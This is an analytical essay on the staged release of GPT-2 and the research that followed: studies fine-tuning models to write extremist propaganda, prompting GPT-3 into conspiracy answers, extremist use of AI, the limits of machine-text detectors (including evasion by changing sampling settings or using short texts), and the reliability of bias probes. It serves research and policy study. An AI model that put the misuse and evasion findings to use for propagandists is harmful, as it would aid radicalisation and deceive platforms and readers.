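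Still, a handful of flags could be a reason to check when the accounts post and where they log in from, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but it would be a poor reason to ban anyone.

### The study's part in the decision to release

In November, OpenAI listed the study second among its findings, under the statement that GPT-2 "can be fine-tuned for misuse". It said CTEC had shown that detectors can give experts reasonable suspicion, but it omitted the study's condition that experts can trust the detector on human text.

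The main text of the November report overstates the evidence more on another point. Solaiman and colleagues write there that CTEC had "confirmed" that fine-tuning on narrower datasets tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human. CTEC had shown that fine-tuned text fooled a detector, but no human readers had judged it. In their appendix, Newhouse and his colleagues list a survey of experts and laypeople as future work, along with an analysis by linguists for signs of machine writing. Text that fools a detector might not fool people. Solaiman and colleagues themselves describe research in which the settings that made GPT-2's text hardest for people to spot differed from those that made it hardest for detectors.

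The claim may well be true, since a separate group had fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write fake product reviews that people found convincing. But a reader of the main text would think a partner had tested the claim on extremist writing, when the partner had only planned to.

CTEC's result was the most worrying one OpenAI received from its partners, and the company released the 1.5B model within weeks. OpenAI explained how Cornell's result affected its decision, but not how it weighed CTEC's.

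A reasonable explanation is that anyone could already fine-tune the 774M model, and CTEC had no evidence that the larger one would write better propaganda. OpenAI's forum monitoring had, however, found nobody misusing the 774M model. CTEC had shown a danger of publishing any capable model that people can modify, and OpenAI had in effect accepted that danger in May, when it released the 355M model. The study was completed in October, too late to affect that choice. It would have been more useful if the researchers had fine-tuned all the sizes on the same texts and compared the results before August, since OpenAI could then have seen how much each release would add to the danger.

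### GPT-3 and the end of fine-tuning as an obstacle

A year later, McGuffie and Newhouse tested GPT-3. GPT-2 had needed hours of training for each ideology, and a model trained on one was no use for another, but GPT-3 needed only a prompt with a few examples of the text the user wanted. When they asked it about the QAnon conspiracy theory without examples, its answers were neutral and mostly factual. When the prompt included three slanted questions and answers, it answered the same questions as a believer would. It also wrote imitation forum threads with several participants, which were much more like the online conversations that had worried CTEC in 2019 than a manifesto is.

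McGuffie and Newhouse printed outputs from their first or second attempt at each prompt, to avoid choosing only the best ones. Their evidence was otherwise weaker than in 2019, because they judged the texts by reading them and reported no measurements. The survey of readers was still only a proposal.

The Middlebury researchers considered OpenAI's safeguards strong. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's parameters, and people could use the model only through a service that OpenAI controlled, so the researchers worried most about a copy without such controls. Before OpenAI released models with downloadable parameters in 2025, it fine-tuned them for misuse to estimate how much harm others could do with them.

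Other researchers later ran a survey much like the one CTEC had planned. In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, Baele, Naserian and Katz (2025) showed experts on extremism fake posts from incel forums (incels are men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships) and fake paragraphs from Islamic State magazines. They report that the texts scored high for credibility and confused leading experts. This supports what Solaiman and colleagues had said was already confirmed, but the study came several years later and used a different method to generate the texts.

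### What extremists have done with AI

By 2026 extremists were clearly using AI, but the best-documented uses were not the ones CTEC had tested. Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (VOX-Pol, 2026) summarises their comparison of jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and networks devoted to violence for its own sake. All four used AI to make images and video, but for quite different purposes. Jihadists favoured religious symbols. They avoided gore because it might alert moderators, and human faces because their doctrine forbids them. The extreme right made jokey pictures of its terrorists in harmless everyday scenes, and some of these pictures drew many thousands of reactions on platforms such as TikTok.

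Much of this material is crude. *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes young supporters of jihadist groups who take popular AI templates, such as dance videos and cartoon filters, and put ideologues and attackers in them. CTEC had imagined a technically minded group training its own model to produce propaganda, but these supporters use ordinary consumer tools and don't need to train anything.

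Some extremists also use chatbots to prepare violence, which the 2019 study did not consider. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has made AI part of its combat and daily operations.

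It is less clear how much difference the propaganda makes. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make propaganda and recruitment easier but not to transform terrorism overnight. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, finds that extremists increasingly use AI for translation and propaganda, but attributes the most sophisticated and scalable harms to cybercriminals. An essay from the Hudson Institute warns against assuming, as it says terrorism researchers often do, that every new technology will bring mass radicalisation.

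These sources contain little about the flood of ideological comments that CTEC feared, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Macdonald and Czerwinsky were describing only their findings on images and video, and an AI-made picture is much easier to recognise than an AI-made comment. Even for pictures, Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) refers only to images presumed to be made by AI. Researchers would have even less evidence to judge short comments by, and if their detectors do as badly on unfamiliar models as Grover did in 2019, they would miss most of the AI-made ones.

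## UT Austin and Oregon: the detection and bias studies still under way

When OpenAI released the 1.5B model, the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) was still studying whether GPT-2's output can be detected after fine-tuning and whether detection methods transfer between models. The University of Oregon was still developing its bias probes. Solaiman and colleagues add little about either project, except that mapping a large model's biases would take many probes, on topics from race and gender to conspiracy theories.

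The partner agreement required monthly updates, so OpenAI may have heard early findings from both universities. But OpenAI listed no result from either in its November statement, and nothing published shows that their work influenced the release. Most of the evidence on detection and bias in the main text of the 2019 report comes from OpenAI's own tests.

### OpenAI's own detectors

OpenAI's simplest detector used only the words and pairs of words in a text, weighted by tf-idf, the measure Middlebury used for its keywords. Half the test texts were human and half were machine-written, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. The detector was 88% accurate on text from the 124M model and 74% on text from the 1.5B model. When OpenAI restricted the models to the 40 most likely words at each step, a common setting called Top-K, accuracy rose to 97% and 93%. The restriction probably removes rare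 words that people use, and their absence shows up in word counts.

OpenAI also tried zero-shot detection, which used the 1.5B model to calculate a text's probability and labelled the text machine-written if that probability was above a threshold. This method was 83% to 85% accurate on Top-K text, which was worse than a detector that counted words. Accuracy fell to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews but kept the original model as the detector. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities the generator assigns to words, so the original model's probabilities match the generator's output less closely.

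OpenAI's Amazon test came closest to addressing UT Austin's question, but it covered only one subject and used a weak detection method. OpenAI's best detector used RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words rather than generate text. After further training on GPT-2's output, it was about 95% accurate on text from the 1.5B model. The fall to 76% does not apply to this detector. Solaiman and colleagues report that training it on a mixture of generation settings helped it detect text from fine-tuned models, including Amazon reviews, but they give no figure.

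A RoBERTa detector trained on text from one GPT-2 size or sampling setting did not always work well on text from another. A detector trained on the 124M model's text was right 99% of the time on that model's text, but 79% of the time on the 1.5B model's. Training on the larger model's text worked much better, and a detector trained that way was right at least 94% of the time on all four sizes. Its training text came from nucleus sampling, in which the number of words the model may choose from varies at each step. A detector trained on the 1.5B model's Top-K text was right 99% of the time on other Top-K text, but did no better than guessing on text the same model wrote with no restriction on word choice. A propagandist could therefore evade a detector trained only on Top-K text by changing the sampling setting.

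All four models were trained on the same web pages, so these tests were easier than testing a detector on text from an unrelated model. Solaiman and colleagues cite research from Facebook in which detectors transferred well between models of similar size and training data, but did much worse when the training data differed. Fine-tuning also had an inconsistent effect on detection. The Grover detector, which missed most of Middlebury's fine-tuned extremist text, reached 97% accuracy on fake Amazon reviews from a fine-tuned 124M model.

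Detection accuracy also depended on the length of the text. OpenAI's transfer tests used passages of roughly 350 words, and the RoBERTa detector's accuracy passed 90% only when the text reached about 70 words, which is longer than many social media comments.

### Why 95% accuracy was not enough

OpenAI thought a deployed detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy because it would have to catch a significant share of machine text with very few false positives, while its opponents changed their settings or fine-tuned their models to avoid it. The need for so few false positives comes from the fact that most posts on a website are human. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 1% are machine-written, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds:

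| Accuracy | Machine posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

With 95% accuracy, people would have written five of every six flagged posts. OpenAI therefore recommended combining its detector with human judgement and metadata, such as how quickly an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address.

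Overall accuracy is a poor way to state the requirement. A detector that caught half of machine posts and wrongly flagged only one human post in 10,000 would be about 75% accurate on OpenAI's balanced test. On the imaginary website, it would flag 5,000 machine posts and 99 human ones, which is good enough for many purposes. OpenAI published its detector's accuracy but not the figure a website would have needed, which is how much machine text the detector would still catch at such a low false positive rate.

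OpenAI acknowledged that people could use the detector to check whether their machine-generated text would escape detection, but released it anyway to help research.

### The later paper from UT Austin

More than two years after the full release, a group at UT Austin's Applied Research Laboratories published *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text* (Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues, 2022). They examined whether a detector can recognise fake scientific abstracts from a fine-tuned GPT-2 when the defender has no access to that model.

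The paper probably grew out of the partnership, but no source confirms this. Its subject matches half of UT Austin's assignment, and Solaiman and colleagues thank one of its authors, Ravi Srinivasan, in the 2019 report. The laboratories (ARL:UT, 2022) also told the US government that their team had been one of the four partners working with OpenAI, and cited the paper as their own work. But they did not say that the partnership had produced it, and the paper doesn't mention a partnership in its main text or acknowledgements. The experiments used the 355M model, which anyone could download from May 2019, so they didn't require private access.

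To simulate an attacker, Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on abstracts from Semantic Scholar, a database of mostly biomedical papers. To simulate a defender, they fine-tuned another copy on different abstracts and used it to produce substitute examples of machine text. They trained a RoBERTa detector on equal numbers of genuine abstracts and these substitutes, then trained it again on a small number of abstracts from the attacker's domain, assuming that an expert had correctly labelled each one as genuine or fake. The substitutes take little effort to make, whereas someone has to find and check the labelled examples.

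This table gives the detector's accuracy on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake abstracts when the substitute examples were biomedical:

| Labelled examples | 500 substitutes | 1,000 substitutes | 10,000 substitutes | 100,000 substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 54% | 67% | 65% |
| 100 | 89% | 89% | 81% | 82% |
| 500 | 82% | 75% | 88% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 89% | 90% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 94% | 95% | 92% |

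Without labels, the detector's accuracy never exceeded 67%, even though the substitutes were also biomedical. Adding 100 labels raised accuracy to 81% with 10,000 substitutes and to 89% with only 500 or 1,000. A detector trained on too many substitutes seems to learn their peculiarities so thoroughly that a few real examples can't correct it. The effect was stronger when the substitutes came from physics, where accuracy with 100 labels fell from 84% to 62% as the number of substitutes rose from 1,000 to 10,000.

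Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a few hundred labels are enough for good performance. That is encouraging for a defender who has caught an attacker once, but the results are uneven. With 1,000 substitutes, accuracy fell from 89% to 75% when the researchers increased the number of labels from 100 to 500, which is hard to explain except as chance variation between training runs. A real defender also wouldn't know in advance that 1,000 substitutes would work better than 10,000, so 89% is somewhat optimistic.

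The detector with 81% accuracy caught 95% of the fake abstracts, which means it wrongly flagged about a third of the genuine ones, too many for a journal to reject papers on that basis. Word counts, which had worked moderately well on ordinary GPT-2 text, reached only 64% accuracy on the abstracts, even with 10,000 examples from the attacker's own model.

Because attacker and defender both used the 355M model, the paper leaves the other half of UT Austin's assignment, transfer between different models, unanswered.

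### False alarms in whole papers

Rodriguez and colleagues also considered an attacker who replaces some paragraphs of a genuine scientific paper. Their detector gave each paragraph a score, s_i, for the probability that a machine wrote it. They combined the scores to estimate the probability that the document contains at least one machine-written paragraph:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − s_i)

Here 1 − s_i is the probability that a person wrote paragraph i. If the paragraphs are independent, the product of these values is the probability that people wrote all of them, and 1 minus the product is the probability that at least one is fake.

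With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector would label a genuine 20-paragraph paper as tampered even if every paragraph looked human, with a score of 0.05. P would be 0.64, because 0.95 to the power of 20 is 0.36. At 0.05 per paragraph, 14 paragraphs are enough for a false alarm. A single genuine paragraph mistakenly scored 0.9 would also cause one, whatever the others score.

In the experiment, the formula caught at least 99% of the tampered papers, but only about 55% of the papers it flagged were tampered. Since the test had 500 papers of each kind, it must have flagged around 400 of the 500 genuine ones. Short paragraphs caused most of the errors because they give the detector little text to analyze.

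Ignoring paragraphs under 1,000 characters raised the detector's accuracy to 98% on papers that were entirely machine-written, but helped much less with papers containing one fake paragraph. The detector found only 37% of these, largely because the filter had removed the fake paragraph from 64% of them. Fake sentences mixed into human paragraphs were even harder to detect. The detector caught 95% of five-sentence passages that were wholly machine-written, but only 33% of those in which two of the five sentences were human.

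### Detecting fine-tuned models since 2022

Newer detectors have the same difficulty with fine-tuned models. *PhantomHunter* (2025) tested existing detectors on output from the open model LLaMA-2 7B after fine-tuning it on increasing numbers of scientific abstracts. Accuracy fell as the amount of fine-tuning text grew, and one detector lost 41% after about 11 million tokens (words or parts of words). But the fine-tuned models still assigned words probabilities similar to their base model's, so a detector built using the common base models may recognise text from a private copy it wasn't trained on.

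Detection also drops sharply for social media posts, which are closer to what OpenAI feared in 2019. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that a trained detector caught all the tweets that unmodified models wrote when given only a topic, even at a low false positive rate. Its accuracy on tweets from a fine-tuned GPT-4o was 72%. Leaving links and user mentions in the tweets raised this to 79%, because the fine-tuned model had not imitated them perfectly.

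Changing the subject or source of the text can hurt detection as much as changing the model. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) measures this with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, where 50% is guessing. Every type of detector in the comparison lost 5 to 30 points when trained on one collection of texts and tested on the other. The best, a RoBERTa detector, still scored 97% in one such test. But in *FIBER* (2026), a RoBERTa detector labelled almost all the scientific text from arXiv, a website for research papers, as human, and caught only about one in 1,000 of the machine-written texts.

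More training on the right material can repair such failures, as Rodriguez and colleagues had found. *C-ReD* (2026), a collection of Chinese texts, includes a test on academic writing by GPT-4o. On that test, a RoBERTa detector scored 40%, worse than guessing, before training on the collection and 99% afterwards. Text from a known source is therefore fairly easy to detect in 2026. UT Austin set out to study the harder situation, in which a defender doesn't know the model, the fine-tuning or the subject.

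### OpenAI's in-house bias test

OpenAI's researchers ran their own small, simple test of bias. They gave the 774M and 1.5B models sentence openings, collected at least 100 continuations per opening, and sorted them by hand. To test for gender bias, for example, they classified the people in the continuations as male, female or genderless.

The models usually described criminals as male. Victims were male only slightly more often than female, but the models tended to describe men as shot, beaten or stabbed, and women as sexually assaulted or abused at home. Police suspects were mostly white or black, and text about God was mostly Christian. When the researchers entered a sentence in Bangla about eating two bananas a day, most of the output was in English or a mixture of languages, and the Bangla in it was gibberish.

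Solaiman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two models on gender, race or religion. Only the language result changed, with the 1.5B model producing Bangla and related languages more often, though frequently as strings of characters and not words. With 100 outputs per model, the test could have missed quite large changes in the other categories, so the result is weak evidence that the larger model was no more biased. If about half of one model's victims were male, the other model's share would have had to differ by about 14 percentage points to be significant. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true gap would have had to be about 20 points.

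The test also lacked neutral comparisons. Models often default to male when describing a person, so the result for "criminal" would be easier to interpret alongside results for neutral words such as "neighbour" or "customer". The result for "victim" helps a little, since it suggests that GPT-2 didn't make everyone in a crime story male to the same degree.

It is also unclear what an unbiased result would have been. Solaiman and colleagues note that men made up 73% of arrests in the United States in 2017, so a model that usually describes criminals as male may be reproducing a real pattern. Reproducing it could be acceptable in a crime novel but harmful in software that screens tenants. OpenAI called the evaluation qualitative and said the probes were not comprehensive. It used the findings in a model card, a public document describing a model's limitations, and called for collaboration on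 better methods.

Oregon's set of probes could have been such a collaboration. Solaiman and colleagues thank Daniel Lowd, a computer scientist at Oregon, for comments on the report, but do not connect him with the project. Searches found no published results from the project.

Outside researchers had meanwhile tested the smallest model. The Register's *Q. If machine learning is so smart* (2019) describes a study by Emily Sheng and others in California, who gave the 124M model and a Google model openings such as "The woman was described as", varying the group named. Classifiers trained on human ratings scored the output. Overall, the models wrote more negatively about black people, men and gay people, but in sentences about occupations they were more negative about women than men. Because the direction of the gender bias depended on the topic, a few openings about crime could not have shown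 how GPT-2 writes about men and women in general.

### How reliable bias probes are

Later research has shown that a probe's wording can create an apparent bias or hide a real one. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) inserted the names of racial groups into otherwise identical sentences, some based on Sheng's, and had models judge each one as positive, neutral or negative. Most models wrongly judged sentences about white people as negative more often than the average for all groups.

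Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are biased against white people. American writers often mention that someone is black but not that someone is white, so phrases like "a white cartoonist" are rare in the training text and the model may handle them poorly. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results better than widespread hostility to white people would. OpenAI had avoided such phrases by having GPT-2 generate the race. But the same habit could still have distorted its counts if GPT-2 left a white suspect's race unstated.

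In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the effect of wording by presenting every statement in two mirrored forms. For example, a model has to rate how strongly it agrees that men make better leaders, and then that women do. They also varied the surrounding instructions and repeated the test in 12 languages with ten models, on six topics related to work. The models consistently favoured female managers and older workers. The models also rejected the view they disfavoured more strongly than they endorsed its opposite. A test with only one form would miss this difference and could make a preference seem much stronger or weaker than it is.

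Mirrored questions make the measurement more robust, but they don't establish whether a preference is unfair. Guey and colleagues call a preference a bias only where there is an outside standard, such as discrimination law for gender and age. A model's answers to direct questions may also differ from its behaviour when it ranks job applications.

Oregon's probes were prompts, but many researchers now use "probe" to mean a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, from which the classifier predicts, for example, whether the text is about a man or a woman. Accurate predictions show that the model contains this information, but not that the information affects what the model writes.

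*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows that these classifiers score far higher in standard tests than on realistic text. Their AUROC is close to 100% when every sentence states the person's gender or other group, but ranges from about 55% to 75% on realistic text, where most sentences contain no such information.

The fall follows from arithmetic. Suppose a share α of texts contains a clue and the classifier reads every clue perfectly. It ranks a pair of texts correctly if at least one has a clue, and has to guess if neither does. Neither has one with probability (1 − α)², so the best possible score is 1 − (1 − α)²/2. The maximum is about 76% if 30% of texts contain a clue, and about 60% if 10% do. Hai and Li's full formula, which also allows for imperfect reading of the clues, predicted the measured scores well across six open models.

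A low score can occur because the model encodes no bias or because the test has too few clues to detect bias. Hai and Li calculate how many texts an auditor needs to distinguish the two cases, and recommend that auditors with fewer texts call their result underpowered rather than treat it as a sign that the model is unbiased.
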